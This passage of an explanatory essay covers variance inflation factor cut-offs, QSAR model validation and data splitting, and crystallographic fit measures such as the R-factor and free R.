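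### Where 4, 5 and 10 come from

O'Brien traces the cut-off of 10 to a 1970 paper by Donald Marquardt, who used it as a guideline for serious collinearity, and to several later textbooks. The rule of 5 corresponds to a 1995 book by Scott Menard, who considers a tolerance (the inverse of the VIF) below 0.20 a cause for concern and one below 0.10 almost certainly a serious problem. O'Brien mentions a rule of 4 but gives no source for it. He also quotes a 1997 Stata manual, in which 10 is the usual informal limit, though some analysts prefer 30.

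| VIF cut-off | R² of the predictor on the others | Correlation, if there are only two predictors | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 5.5 |

The cut-offs seem to be little more than round numbers, and none of the rules O'Brien quotes includes the sample size. Jeng (2023), in *Why a Variance Inflation Factor of 10 Is Not an Ideal Cutoff*, finds recommendations from 2 to 10 in the literature and no consensus. The choice of cut-off can affect which variables stay in the model. In the body-clock study, the researchers removed predictors only if their VIF was above 10, so they kept habitual wake time, which had a VIF of 6.24. Under a strict cut-off of 5, they would have had to delete it.

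VIFs also rise with the number of predictors, for the same reason that R² was high in Freedman's experiment. In *Stepwise regression revisited*, Salmerón Gómez and García García (2025) show that this happens even when the added variables are not closely related, and propose an adjusted VIF to compensate. With 100 observations and 91 unrelated predictors, the typical VIF would be above 10.

### Simulations across sample sizes

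*The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results* (van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis, 2026) examines how much sample size matters. The study simulated regressions with 100 to 100,000 observations and VIFs from 1 to 50, using 1,000 data sets for each combination. The outcome depended on six predictors, and the study tracked one whose true coefficient was 2.

When the model was correct, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, even at a VIF of 50, though they were wider. At that VIF, the estimates missed the true value by 0.99 on average with 100 observations and by 0.03 with 100,000. The variance formula predicts almost the same errors, 1.02 and 0.03.

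They also calculated how often the whole interval lay within 0.19 of the true coefficient. With 1,000 observations, this happened 80% of the time when the VIF was 1 and never when it was 3 or higher. The rate fell to zero at a VIF of 15 with 5,000 observations and at a VIF of 30 with 10,000. These cutoffs all equal a VIF of 3 per 1,000 observations, so for this purpose a sensible limit would grow in proportion to the sample size, whereas a fixed limit of 10 is far too lenient for 1,000 observations and needlessly strict for 50,000.

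Van der Lubbe and colleagues then left out one of the other predictors, whose true coefficient was 3. Even when the VIF was only about 1.1, the interval never lay within 0.19 of the true value. In this design, a VIF of 1.1 means that the predictors correlate at 0.18 with each other. By the formula for omitted-variable bias, leaving out the predictor then shifts the main coefficient by about 0.31, which exceeds the 0.19 margin at any sample size.

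They conclude that omitting a correlated predictor gives much worse estimates than keeping it, and that researchers should rarely remove predictors just to reduce the VIF. How much worse the estimates get depends on the strength of the omitted predictor, and they chose a strong one. Omitting a predictor with a coefficient of 0.1 would have moved the main estimate by only 0.01.

### False positives below every threshold

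O'Brien's defence of high VIFs assumes that the model is correct apart from sampling error. In *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?*, the management scholars Arturs Kalnins and Kendall Praitis Hill (2025) show that if a regression omits a relevant variable, collinearity among the included variables can inflate the resulting bias and push their coefficients in opposite directions. False positives can then occur even when VIFs are low.

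Suppose that management quality affects the profits of 500 firms, but research spending and advertising do not. The analyst has no measure of management quality. All the variables have a variance of 1, and each unit of management quality adds 0.5 to profits. Research spending has a correlation of 0.8 with advertising and 0.2 with management quality. Advertising and management quality are uncorrelated.

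A regression of profits on research and advertising gives expected coefficients of 0.28 and −0.22, with t-statistics of about 3.8 and −3.0. Both effects are spurious, yet both VIFs are 2.8, below the thresholds of 4, 5 and 10. If research and advertising were uncorrelated, the coefficient on research would be only 0.10. Collinearity multiplies this bias by the VIF but the standard error only by the square root of the VIF, so the spurious effect becomes more statistically significant. Adding management quality to the regression would correct both coefficients, but it would also raise the VIF of research from 2.8 to 3.1, so an analyst looking only at VIFs would prefer the model without it.

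This is more than a theoretical worry. Kalnins (2018), in *Multicollinearity*, found 64 articles in the *Strategic Management Journal* with pairs of correlated variables that had large, significant coefficients of opposite sign. Kalnins shows that such results may be false positives, which does not establish that these 64 were. The paper suggests suspicion when three signs occur together:

- Two predictors have a correlation of about 0.3 or more in absolute value.
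- Their coefficients have opposite signs although they are positively correlated, or the same sign although they are negatively correlated.
- One predictor's coefficient has the opposite sign to its simple correlation with the outcome.

The six-plot potato regression had all three. Fertiliser and water had a correlation of 0.94 but coefficients of opposite sign, and water was positively correlated with yield.

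Kalnins and Praitis Hill disagree with O'Brien only in part. Their 2025 paper, *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors*, confirms that VIFs far above the thresholds may be benign, but only if the regression is perfectly specified, which is a severe condition for most observational studies. O'Brien is right that the standard error already accounts for collinearity, but it measures only sampling error, and collinearity also magnifies other kinds of error. The sociologists Winship and Western likewise warn that when predictors are nearly collinear, small departures from the assumptions can change the estimates a lot.

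Deletion can help in such cases. Deleting advertising reduces the false coefficient of research from 0.28 to 0.10, whereas deleting fertiliser in the farm example created a false effect of 0.95. Kalnins (2022), in *When does multicollinearity bias coefficients and cause type 1 errors?*, concludes that estimates are sometimes more accurate without a correlated variable, and that researchers should always present both specifications. The VIF can't be used to distinguish these two situations, and it was higher in the farm example, where deletion did the most damage.

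### Lowering the VIF without changing the model

An analyst can also reduce VIFs without deleting anything. Many regressions include an interaction, which is the product of two predictors and lets the effect of one depend on the level of the other:

y = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₁x₂ + error.

The product x₁x₂ is often highly correlated with x₁ and x₂, so the VIFs are high. A popular remedy is mean-centring, which subtracts each variable's mean before multiplying. Echambadi and Hess (2007) prove in *Mean-Centering Does Not Alleviate Collinearity Problems in Moderated Multiple Regression Models* that centring adds no precision.

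The proof starts by writing x₁ as (x₁ − m₁) + m₁ and x₂ as (x₂ − m₂) + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the means. Multiplying out turns the original equation into the centred one. The interaction coefficient is still a₃, the coefficient of centred x₁ is a₁ + a₃m₂, and that of centred x₂ is a₂ + a₃m₁. The two equations can produce the same predictions, so least squares gives them the same residuals and R². Any effect has the same estimate and standard error whichever equation it is calculated from.

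Echambadi and Hess illustrate this with 10,203 consumer evaluations of brand extensions, which are new kinds of products sold under a familiar brand name. The predictors include the quality of the original brand, how well the new product can substitute for the old one, and the interaction between these two.

| | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| VIF of the interaction | 16.05 | 1.02 |
| VIF of substitutability | 13.69 | 1.31 |
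| Interaction coefficient (standard error) | 0.034 (0.005) | 0.034 (0.005) |
| Substitutability coefficient (standard error) | −0.047 (0.026) | 0.132 (0.008) |
| R² | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Centring gives the coefficient of substitutability the expected sign and a much smaller standard error because it changes what the coefficient measures. The uncentred coefficient is the effect of substitutability for a brand with a quality of zero, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7. The centred coefficient is the effect for a brand of average quality, 5.198. The uncentred model gives the same effect at average quality, since −0.047 + 5.198 × 0.034 is about 0.13.

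Defenders of centring reply that the two camps mean different things by collinearity. Centring usually reduces "micro" collinearity, which concerns individual correlations and coefficients. It doesn't change "macro" collinearity, which concerns the predictors as a set and is measured by the determinant of their cross-product matrix or the model's R². This is correct, and centring is a convenient way to get an effect at the average. But the VIF is a micro measure, so a fall from 16 to 1 is no evidence that the data have become more informative. Researchers also often overlook that centring changes what the coefficients mean. Of 70 marketing papers that used centring between 1994 and 2004, Echambadi and Hess found only four that explicitly mentioned this change.

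The sociologist Paul Allison gives a similar example with a categorical variable in *When Can You Safely Ignore Multicollinearity?* (2012). Suppose 45% of people are married, 45% have never married and 10% are formerly married. If the formerly married are the reference group, the indicator variables for the other two groups have VIFs of at least 3. If the married are the reference group instead, the minimum VIF falls to 1.1, although the fitted model is identical.

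### Programs that prune by VIF

Several automated methods include a VIF threshold in model building. In *Mixed Integer Quadratic Optimization Formulations for Eliminating Multicollinearity*, the program searches for the best subset of predictors subject to an upper limit on the VIFs. *Interpretable and Transferable Models to Understand the Impact of Lockdown Measures* (2020) describes air-quality models whose selection algorithm filters out variables with VIFs above 2.5 and then picks the candidate model with the lowest AIC. Researchers predicting domestic violence in *The role of alcohol outlet visits derived from mobile phone location data* (2022) removed variables step by step until every VIF was below 5. One remaining variable met the threshold with a VIF of 4.993 but overlapped with another variable, so they pruned further.

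Pruning is least harmful when the only goal is prediction. On the farm, the model with only water has an R² of 0.45 against 0.50 for the correct model, so it predicts almost as well wherever farmers keep applying water and fertiliser together, but it would fail on a farm that used one without the other. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026), which describes an anomaly detector for water-treatment plants, claims that a feature with a VIF above 10 can be "safely removed without losing detection capability". This is doubtful as a general rule. When two sensors normally agree, a disagreement between them may be the first sign of a fault or an attack, and a detector that reads only one of them can't detect the disagreement.

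Selecting terms by VIF matters more when the selected terms are themselves the scientific result. *AutoSINDy* (2026) describes software that searches for the equations governing a physical system. The software considers candidate terms from simple to complex. In one optional mode, it accepts a term only if its VIF relative to those already accepted is below a threshold. The experiments mainly used a limit on pairwise correlations instead, because it was faster and gave competitive results.

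Either rule can reject a true term, because the VIF depends on the range over which x was measured and not on the physical law. If measurements of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, x and x² have a correlation of 0.97 and a VIF of 16. A program that has accepted x will reject x² under the rule of 10, even if the true law is quadratic. If the measurements are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the VIF is 1 and the program can keep both terms.

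A low VIF does not protect against overfitting, although some researchers treat it as if it does. Freedman's random predictors, for example, would have passed VIF screening easily. *Multivariate scaling of proton and ion energies, divergence, and charge states* (2025), a study of particles accelerated by lasers, combines backward elimination, t-tests and VIF screening, and states that the resulting model "avoids overfitting". It does recommend other regression methods instead of deleting variables if VIFs are high.

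### Uses of the VIF and alternatives to deletion

The full title of Kalnins and Praitis Hill's paper answers its own question with "Absolutely Nothing". That is too harsh, because the VIF is useful for planning a study and for explaining a wide confidence interval. A researcher who expects a VIF of 4 needs four times as many observations as with uncorrelated predictors. After the study, Salmerón-Gómez, García-García and García-Pérez (2020), in *Overcoming the inconsistences of the variance inflation factor*, offer a simple check. Collinearity can account for an insignificant coefficient if

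VIF > (critical t / observed t)².

Salmerón-Gómez and colleagues apply the check to 17 years of data on mortgage debt, in which three predictors gave an R² of 0.92 but none was significant. The VIFs ranged from 189 to 590, while the limits from the formula were between 2 and 19, so collinearity could explain why none of the three was significant. The check assumes that each estimate would have been the same without collinearity. They find this assumption implausible and redefine the VIF. Allison, commenting on a later version of the redefinition, was not persuaded that it was an improvement.

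How to handle a high VIF depends on what the variables are for. If the collinear variables are only controls, the analyst can leave them alone. Allison studied whether graduation rates differ between public and private colleges, controlling for average SAT and ACT admission test scores. The test scores had VIFs above 5, but the public-private variable had a VIF of 1.04, so its coefficient lost almost no precision. If two variables measure the same thing, O'Brien suggests combining them or dropping one, because the reason for doing so is then theoretical.

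If the two variables are different and both matter, the analyst can keep both, report the wide intervals and test them jointly. On the farm where fertiliser adds 0.3 tonnes, this test would almost always show that water and fertiliser together predict yield, but not which is responsible. Van der Lubbe and colleagues also suggest choosing the set of variables in advance or using penalised regression, such as the lasso, which introduces some bias to reduce variance.

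None of these options removes the bias caused by an unmeasured variable. To address it, Kalnins and Praitis Hill recommend instrumental variables where valid ones exist, and Winship and Western propose a Bayesian estimator whose intervals include uncertainty about the specification. Echambadi and Hess prefer to deal with collinearity before data collection, if possible through a factorial design, which combines every level of one variable with every level of the other. A farmer who assigned those combinations to plots at random would bring the VIF close to 1 without deleting any variables, and would also keep the best soil from systematically getting the most fertiliser.

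## Predicting chemical activity: R-squared and its cross-validated version as entry requirements

A chemist who adds a carbon atom to a drug molecule changes its size, shape and solubility all at once, and so can't vary them independently as a farmer can vary water and fertiliser. Chemists still want to know which properties matter, because making and testing each molecule is slow. A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) is a statistical model that predicts a molecule's biological activity, such as how strongly it blocks an enzyme, from descriptors, which are numbers computed from its structure. Early models used a few descriptors with a clear physical meaning, such as how readily the molecule dissolves in fat, but programs can now compute thousands of descriptors.

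The chemist Hugo Kubinyi (2004) describes a common situation in which a chemist synthesises about 30 compounds, a biologist measures their activity, and a modeller loads 1,500 descriptors into a program and derives an equation containing only a few of them. The usual entry requirements for such an equation are a high R² and a cross-validated R² (q²) above about 0.5. Many papers also report low VIFs, but readers can't tell from these how many other descriptors the program tried.

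### Chance correlation

Chemists knew about this danger a decade before Freedman's experiment. Topliss and Costello (1972), in *Chance correlations in structure-activity studies using multiple regression analysis*, simulated descriptor searches on random numbers. The rule of thumb that an equation should have at least five compounds per descriptor is usually traced to their work.

A rule in that form misses most of the problem. Topliss and Edwards (1979), in *Chance factors in studies of quantitative structure-activity relationships*, stress the difference between the number of variables screened and the number that end up in the equation. They ran stepwise regression on random numbers for many combinations of variables and observations. Chance correlations were less common than in the earlier study, but high R² values still turned up often under some conditions, and several published QSARs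 proved less significant than reported. IUPAC, the international body for chemical terminology, gives an example in its glossary entry for *chance correlation* with 15 compounds and 20 random descriptors. The average R² is 0.81, with only about four descriptors in the equation.

The table below gives rough calculations for 30 compounds and an equation with four descriptors. The descriptors are all random numbers, and a program adds them to the equation one at a time, each time choosing the one that fits best.

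| Random descriptors searched | Typical R² of the four chosen |
|---|---|
| 4 (no search) | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.6 |
| 1,500 | 0.85 |

Every equation in the table has 7.5 compounds per descriptor and so satisfies the rule of five.

A large pool of descriptors is much less dangerous if nobody selects from it. Partial least squares, a method common in QSAR, compresses all the descriptors into a few combined variables. *The probability of chance correlation using partial least squares* reports far fewer chance correlations than with stepwise regression. With 21 compounds and the descriptors of one popular three-dimensional method, q² exceeded 0.25 by chance in less than 5% of trials. However, partial least squares can miss even a perfect relationship if the pool contains too many irrelevant descriptors.

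### Cross-validated R-squared

The usual q² comes from leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one molecule at a time. Its formula is

q² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷ₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the measured activity of molecule i, ŷ₍ᵢ₎ is the prediction from the equation fitted without it, and ȳ is the average activity. A perfect model has a q² of 1, and a model that predicts worse than the average activity has a negative one. On the six potato plots, the fertiliser line has an R² of 0.80 and a q² of 0.51.

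If the descriptors stay the same throughout, q² adds surprisingly little to R². In least squares, leaving out a molecule multiplies its error by 1/(1 − h), where h is its leverage, a measure of how unusual its descriptors are. With k descriptors and n molecules, the leverages average (k + 1)/n, so q² is roughly

1 − (1 − R²) / (1 − (k + 1)/n)².

A much-studied data set, named after the chemist David Selwood, shows how close this is. It contains 31 compounds and 53 descriptors, from which a program can build 317,682 equations with up to four descriptors. The best has three descriptors and an R² of 0.72. The formula predicts a q² of 0.63, and Kubinyi (2004) reports 0.647 in *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models*.

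By the same formula, the four random descriptors picked from 1,500 have a q² of about 0.78, well above the threshold. They pass because the program used all 30 molecules to pick them, so each molecule left out of the fit had already influenced that choice. To get a valid q², the modeller must repeat the entire descriptor search each time a molecule is left out. With random descriptors, q² then falls below zero, because the predictions vary widely but are unrelated to the activities.

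Some programs make the cross-validated score the target of the search. *Variable selection with genetic algorithms using repeated cross-validation of PLS regression models* (2017) describes one that evolves sets of variables, keeping those with the best cross-validated predictions. On chemical data, the sets it chose predicted outside observations better than sets chosen using other scores. Cross-validation can therefore guide a search well, even though the chosen set's score is inflated.

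### Shuffling the activities

Another check is y-randomisation. The modeller shuffles the activities among the molecules, which destroys any relation between activity and structure, and builds a model from the shuffled data. If models built this way are often as good as the original, the original probably reflects a chance correlation.

The check works only if the modeller repeats the descriptor search after every shuffle. Kubinyi ran it on the Selwood data with and without repeating the search, using 1,000 shuffles for each version. The best equation for the unshuffled data has an F statistic of 23.3.

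| Procedure after each shuffle | 95% of F values below | 99% of F values below |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the three original descriptors | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| Search all 317,682 equations again | 12.3 | 16.0 |

An equation with an F of 10 would look significant at the 1% level under the first procedure, but it is unremarkable under the second. The first procedure compares an equation selected by a search with equations obtained without one.

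The real equation passes even the correct test. But when Kubinyi replaced the descriptors with random numbers, the best F rose steadily with the number of descriptors searched. By extrapolation, searching 120 to 150 random descriptors, far fewer than the 1,500 a program might compute, would produce a higher F than the real equation more than 5% of the time.

*y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007) explains that random numbers are a harsher comparison than shuffled activities because real descriptors are correlated with one another, so a pool of 53 offers fewer distinct chances of a lucky fit than 53 random columns. The paper recommends comparing a model with both baselines and reports that several recently published equations failed. Readers often can't run the shuffled version because authors don't publish the full pool of descriptors, but they can run the random-number version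 if they know the pool's size.

### Accuracy on external molecules

An equation that passes y-randomisation is unlikely to be pure chance, but it may still predict badly. Kubinyi randomly split the Selwood compounds into 21 for training and 10 for testing, searched all the equations on the training compounds, and repeated this 1,000 times. About 75% of the winning equations had a q² above 0.6, but only 44% predicted the test compounds better than an average would have, and 1.6% reached an R² of 0.6 on them. (Elsewhere Kubinyi counts 56 of the 1,000 equations above 0.6 on both measures, which contradicts the 1.6%, but both figures are small.) The descriptors probably carry some real information, as y-randomisation suggests, but with 317,682 candidate equations and only 21 training compounds, much of the winning equation's fit is due to luck.

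Golbraikh and Tropsha (2002), in *Beware of q2!*, showed that the problem extended beyond one data set and beyond linear regression. They applied a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts a molecule's activity from the activities of the most similar known molecules, to several data sets. q² did not correlate with accuracy on the test molecules in any of them. They concluded that a high q² is necessary for a predictive model but not sufficient, and that only tests on molecules not used to build the model can establish its reliability.

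A high q² is not strictly necessary for a high external R². Kubinyi describes a one-descriptor model of 31 steroids, one of which is an outlier. When the outlier is in the test set, q² is 0.73 and the external R² is 0.48. When a different split puts it in the training set, q² is 0.45, below the usual threshold, but the external R² is 0.91. A single compound can make the result from a ten-molecule test set look much better or worse than it should.

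Golbraikh and Tropsha proposed acceptance criteria to replace the reliance on q²:

- q² above 0.5 on the training set.
- R² above 0.6 between observed and predicted activities in the test set.
- An R² close to that value when the line relating observed to predicted activities has to pass through zero.
- A slope close to 1 for that line.

These criteria became widely used, but Tropsha's later paper with Alexander and Winkler, *Beware of R2* (2015), shows that bad models can pass them. Fitting a new line to the test results corrects some of the model's errors before measuring them. In one constructed example, every prediction is 85% of the true value, so observed and predicted values are perfectly correlated. The fitted line has an R² of 1, and its slope of 0.85 is close enough to 1 to pass. But the typical error is 1.3 units when the activities span only 2.5, and comparing the predictions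 directly with the observations gives an R² of −1.28. In a less extreme example, the R² is 0.60 for the fitted line and 0.22 for the predictions themselves.

Alexander and colleagues recommend a directly calculated test-set R² above 0.6 and a typical error below 10% of the range of activities. R² alone would be easy to raise without improving the model. In one of their illustrations, adding molecules with more extreme activities raises it from 0.49 to 0.79 while the errors stay the same size. They accept that a model that fails their criteria can still be useful for ranking. Their model of melting points had an R² of only 0.17 on 154 test compounds, but the rank correlation between its predictions and the true values was 0.66. That may be enough to decide which compounds to make first.

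### When the test set joins the search

Once journals require external validation, a modeller whose equation fails has a reason to try another equation, or another split of the data. In *The Trouble with QSAR*, Johnson (2008), a chemist at Bristol-Myers Squibb, criticises modellers who test one model after another until one predicts the validation set well. Trying different splits can also produce a passing result. If, as Kubinyi's figures suggest, 1.6% of random splits produce an equation with an external R² above 0.6, a modeller who tries 100 splits has an 80% chance of finding at least one, and the published paper would describe only that split, with a proper test set.

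The recommended practice also uses test sets for selection, though openly. *Best practices for developing predictive QSAR models* (Tropsha, 2010) describes a workflow in which the modeller makes many training and test sets, builds models with many combinations of descriptors and methods, and keeps only those that pass both the internal and the external thresholds. The test-set R² has become a design criterion, like the residual tests in Hendry's equations. Tropsha allows for this by setting aside another group of molecules that plays no part in the selection, and by having a laboratory test the final predictions. One project started from 48 known inhibitors of an enzyme, kept 104 models, and used them to screen 9.5 million compounds. The models flagged 79 as likely inhibitors, and Tropsha lists the project among those with experimental confirmation. Measuring a newly chosen compound is the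 best protection available, because its activity was not in any data set during the search for models.

Modellers can also choose which criterion to report. *Externally Predictive QSAR Models*, by Chirico, Papa and Gramatica, lists five rival measures of external accuracy, including three versions of q² for test sets and the Golbraikh–Tropsha criteria. *Beware of Unreliable Q2!*, by Todeschini, Ballabio and Grisoni (2016), compared such measures against a set of theoretical conditions and found that only one met them all. Neither paper measures how often modellers calculate several and report only the most favourable.

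### The OECD principles and the question of mechanism

Regulators use QSARs to assess chemicals that nobody has tested. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has five principles for validating a model for this purpose. Tropsha lists them:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact effect that the model predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
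3. a defined domain of applicability
4. appropriate measures of goodness of fit, robustness and predictivity
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible

They contain no numerical thresholds, which makes them harder to game than the criteria above but also leaves more to judgement. The domain of applicability is the range of molecules for which the model should make predictions at all. A common rule accepts a new molecule if its average distance to its nearest training molecules is at most

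D + Zs,

where D and s are the mean and standard deviation of the same distance within the training set. The modeller sets Z. In one of Tropsha's examples, models judged 64 compounds that an earlier screen had wrongly flagged as inhibitors. With Z at 0.5, the models covered 25 of them and got 20 right. With Z at 3, they covered 55 and got 47 right. The stricter domain gave up more than half of the predictions without any gain in accuracy, at least on this small sample. Because Z affects both the coverage and the score, a modeller who picks it after seeing the test results can improve the apparent accuracy by excluding inconvenient molecules.

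Johnson thinks modellers neglected the fifth principle. He argues that QSAR has a poor record because a search over so many descriptors yields many equations with nearly equal statistics, each a different hypothesis about why the molecules are active. Modellers pick the equation with the best score, then interpret its descriptors as causes. They use test molecules only as a yes-or-no check and rarely choose them to challenge a particular interpretation. If an equation links activity to a molecule's charge, for instance, a chemist could test that interpretation by making pairs of molecules that differ in charge and as little else as possible.

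Johnson argues that reliable prediction requires some basis in physical reality. This claim is too strong for molecules very similar to those in the training set, where a stand-in for the real cause can predict well, as water did on the potato farm. It is much more convincing for new kinds of molecules. Johnson also accepts part of a rival explanation by the chemist Gerald Maggiora, that small changes in structure sometimes cause abrupt changes in activity. However, he thinks these abrupt changes would produce a few bad misses, whereas in practice most predictions are poor.

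### How to divide the molecules

Modern molecular machine learning uses larger data sets and neural networks, but modellers still have to choose test molecules. Chemists make molecules in families, so a random split puts similar molecules in both the training and test sets, and a model can score well by memorizing them. The usual remedy is a scaffold split, which puts all molecules with the same core ring structure in the same set.

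Estimates of how much a scaffold split worsens measured performance, compared with a random one, vary widely. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), it raised one model's typical error by 38%, from 1.083 to 1.492. In *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026), a model that predicts whether molecules enter the brain was tested on 200 scaffold splits, with every data-dependent step refitted each time. Its AUC, a ranking score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell only from 0.972 to 0.959. The paper cites this as confirmation that the model's performance does not depend on random splitting.

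Scaffold splits don't reliably separate similar molecules, which weakens that conclusion. In the brain data, 843 of the 1,102 scaffolds each occur in only one molecule, so for those molecules the split is no different from a random one. *Monroe* (2026) measured the separation on another collection, in which about two thirds of the molecules have a scaffold of their own. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between a test molecule and its closest training molecule was 0.532 under random splits and 0.443 under scaffold splits. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) also warns that nearly identical scaffolds can be divided between the training and test sets, which inflates the scores.

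The split also affects how models compare. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) compared older methods, which use fixed lists of structural features, with neural networks under three increasingly strict splits. The older methods' average score fell from 0.635 to 0.563 and then 0.442. They stayed ahead, but their lead shrank, presumably because part of it came from interpolating between closely related molecules. Results also vary between repeated splits of the same type, which can hide real differences between models or suggest false ones. *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* (2026) therefore repeats five-fold cross-validation 200 times.

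*Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) proposes a harder test of molecules from sparsely populated regions of the data, chosen without looking at their activities. That rule leaves less room for picking a favourable test set, but a harder test doesn't always give a more accurate estimate of performance. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that scaffold splits overestimate performance across 60 cancer cell data sets. It also cites earlier work by Robert Sheridan in which splits that force training and test molecules far apart made models look worse than they proved in use. Sheridan got the most realistic estimates by training on older molecules and testing on newer ones, as a drug company would. Most public data sets don't record when chemists tested each molecule, so few researchers can do the same.

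## Protein structures: fit and geometry scores that software also optimises

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so chemists want to know the protein's shape as well as the drug's. An atomic model gives the position of each atom in the protein, usually leaving out the hydrogens. As with a regression, software adjusts the model to fit data, and scientists judge the result by a few diagnostics. They deposit their models in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that crystallographers set up in 1971. Kleywegt, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation*, recount that in the late 1980s some crystallographers began to realise that their models varied in reliability and that a few were completely wrong. Crystallographers responded with new diagnostics, and software has since begun to optimise several of them.

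### Fitting atoms to diffraction data

In X-ray crystallography, a researcher passes X-rays through a protein crystal and records thousands of spots, called reflections. The brightness of a reflection gives the amplitude of a wave but not its phase, meaning where its peaks fall. A computer needs both to calculate a map of the protein's electrons, so researchers take their first phases from additional experiments or from a similar protein with a known structure. They build atoms into the map, by hand or with automatic tools, and then a program refines the model. It moves the atoms to minimise

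(misfit to the data) + w × (departure from normal geometry).

The geometry term consists of restraints, which penalise bond lengths and other features that differ from their known values, and w sets their weight. The refined model supplies phases for a new map, and the researcher repeats the cycle. However, phases from a wrong model tend to produce a map that resembles that model.

The standard measure of fit is the R-factor. From the model, a program calculates the amplitude that each reflection should have, and then

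R = Σ|F_obs − F_calc| / ΣF_obs,

where F_obs is the observed amplitude and F_calc the calculated one. If three reflections have observed amplitudes of 100, 60 and 40 and calculated amplitudes of 90, 66 and 36, R is 20/200, or 0.10. A perfect fit gives 0, atoms placed at random give about 0.59, and a good protein model often has an R-factor near 0.2.

Refinement minimises nearly the same misfit that the R-factor measures. A low R-factor, like a high R², therefore depends partly on how freely the model could adjust. That freedom depends on the resolution of the data. Resolution is the size of the finest detail in the data, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), so smaller values are better. The number of reflections is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of this value.

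The birch pollen allergen Bet v 1 has roughly 1,200 atoms other than hydrogen. Each atom usually has three coordinates and a number for how smeared out it is, which makes about 4,800 adjustable parameters. Rupp (2012), in *Detection and analysis of unusual features in the structural model*, lists 9,658 reflections for one variant of the protein at 2.0 Å, or about two per parameter. For a nearly identical variant at 2.8 Å there are 3,184, fewer than one per parameter. Restraints make up for the shortage by adding chemical knowledge, but any chemically sensible chain can satisfy them, even one in the wrong place.

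### A protein traced backwards

In their 1995 paper *Where freedom is given, liberties are taken*, Gerard Kleywegt and Alwyn Jones showed how badly the R-factor can mislead. A protein chain has a direction because its two ends are chemically different. Kleywegt and Jones took a protein of known structure, deliberately traced its chain backwards through the map, and refined the result. Almost every amino acid was in the wrong place, yet the R-factor fell to about 0.21. The R-factor for reflections that the refinement had not used was about 0.62, slightly worse than for atoms placed at random.

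Researchers have made mistakes of this size by accident. In *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank*, Read, Adams and colleagues (2011) name backwards chains and models built into a mirror-image map as the gross errors that checks most obviously need to catch. *Science* published a model with this mirror-image error, of an ABC transporter, a protein that moves molecules across cell membranes. According to *Avoidable errors in deposited macromolecular structures* (2014), the researchers then described the protein as a mixture of several conformations, which multiplies the adjustable parameters. They retracted the paper after another group determined the structure again.

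Researchers can also add unnecessary parameters inadvertently if they overlook some of a crystal's symmetry and model several copies of a molecule where one would do. According to *Avoidable errors in deposited macromolecular structures*, such models may not be completely wrong but are always of lower quality, "despite very good statistics".

### The free R value

Kleywegt and Jones also calculated the free R, which Axel Brünger proposed in *Nature* in 1992 by analogy with cross-validation. Before refinement, the researcher sets aside a random sample of the reflections, usually 5% to 10%, and the program never fits the model to them. The free R is the R-factor for this sample alone. The 2.0 Å birch pollen model has an ordinary R-factor of 0.197 and a free R of 0.240. This gap of about 0.04 is normal, whereas the gap for the backwards protein was about 0.4.

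Brünger's examples showed that the free R closely tracked the accuracy of a model's phases. Read and colleagues, an expert task force advising the PDB, wrote in 2011 that crystallographers generally considered it the most useful global measure of agreement between model and data. It still depends on the separation between the free reflections and everything else, which can break down in several ways:

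- Symmetry can make some reflections near-duplicates of others. If one member of a pair is in the free set and the other is not, refinement has in effect already used the free one. Read and colleagues warn that this artificially lowers the free R.
- A researcher may include the free reflections in the last rounds of refinement or deposit the wrong free set. Joosten, Salzemann and colleagues (2009), in *PDB_REDO*, point out that anyone who then recalculates the free R gets a value that is too low.
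- The free set may be too small. With 162 free reflections, the number in the 2.8 Å birch pollen data, chance alone moves a free R of 0.30 by roughly 0.02 in either direction.

Researchers also use the free R to choose between models. The PDB_REDO project automatically refines deposited models again with newer methods. For each structure, the program tried seven values of the weight on the data relative to the restraints, rejected models with distorted angles or too large a gap between the two R values, and kept the one with the lowest free R. This made the free R part of the search, like a cross-validated score used to pick a model. Choosing among seven similar models can lower the free R only slightly by chance, and Joosten and colleagues also checked the results with a geometry score not used in the selection. The most successful version of the procedure gave 67% of 15,034 models a lower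 free R than their depositors had reported, and the geometry score improved at all resolutions.

Even an untouched free R is a single number for the whole molecule. Headd, Echols and colleagues (2012), in *Use of knowledge-based restraints in phenix.refine to improve macromolecular refinement*, note that both R values become less sensitive to local changes in the model as resolution gets worse. A few misplaced amino acids can matter to a drug designer, so crystallographers also need to check each part of the chain.

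### Backbone angles as a check and as a target

The best-known local check is the Ramachandran plot. Each amino acid in a protein's backbone has two bonds around which the chain can rotate freely, with angles called φ and ψ. Most combinations of these angles would push atoms into each other. Read and colleagues plotted 582,000 amino acids from reliable structures and found more than half of the plot empty. Only about 1 in 2,000 fell outside the allowed regions, and crystallographers call these outliers.

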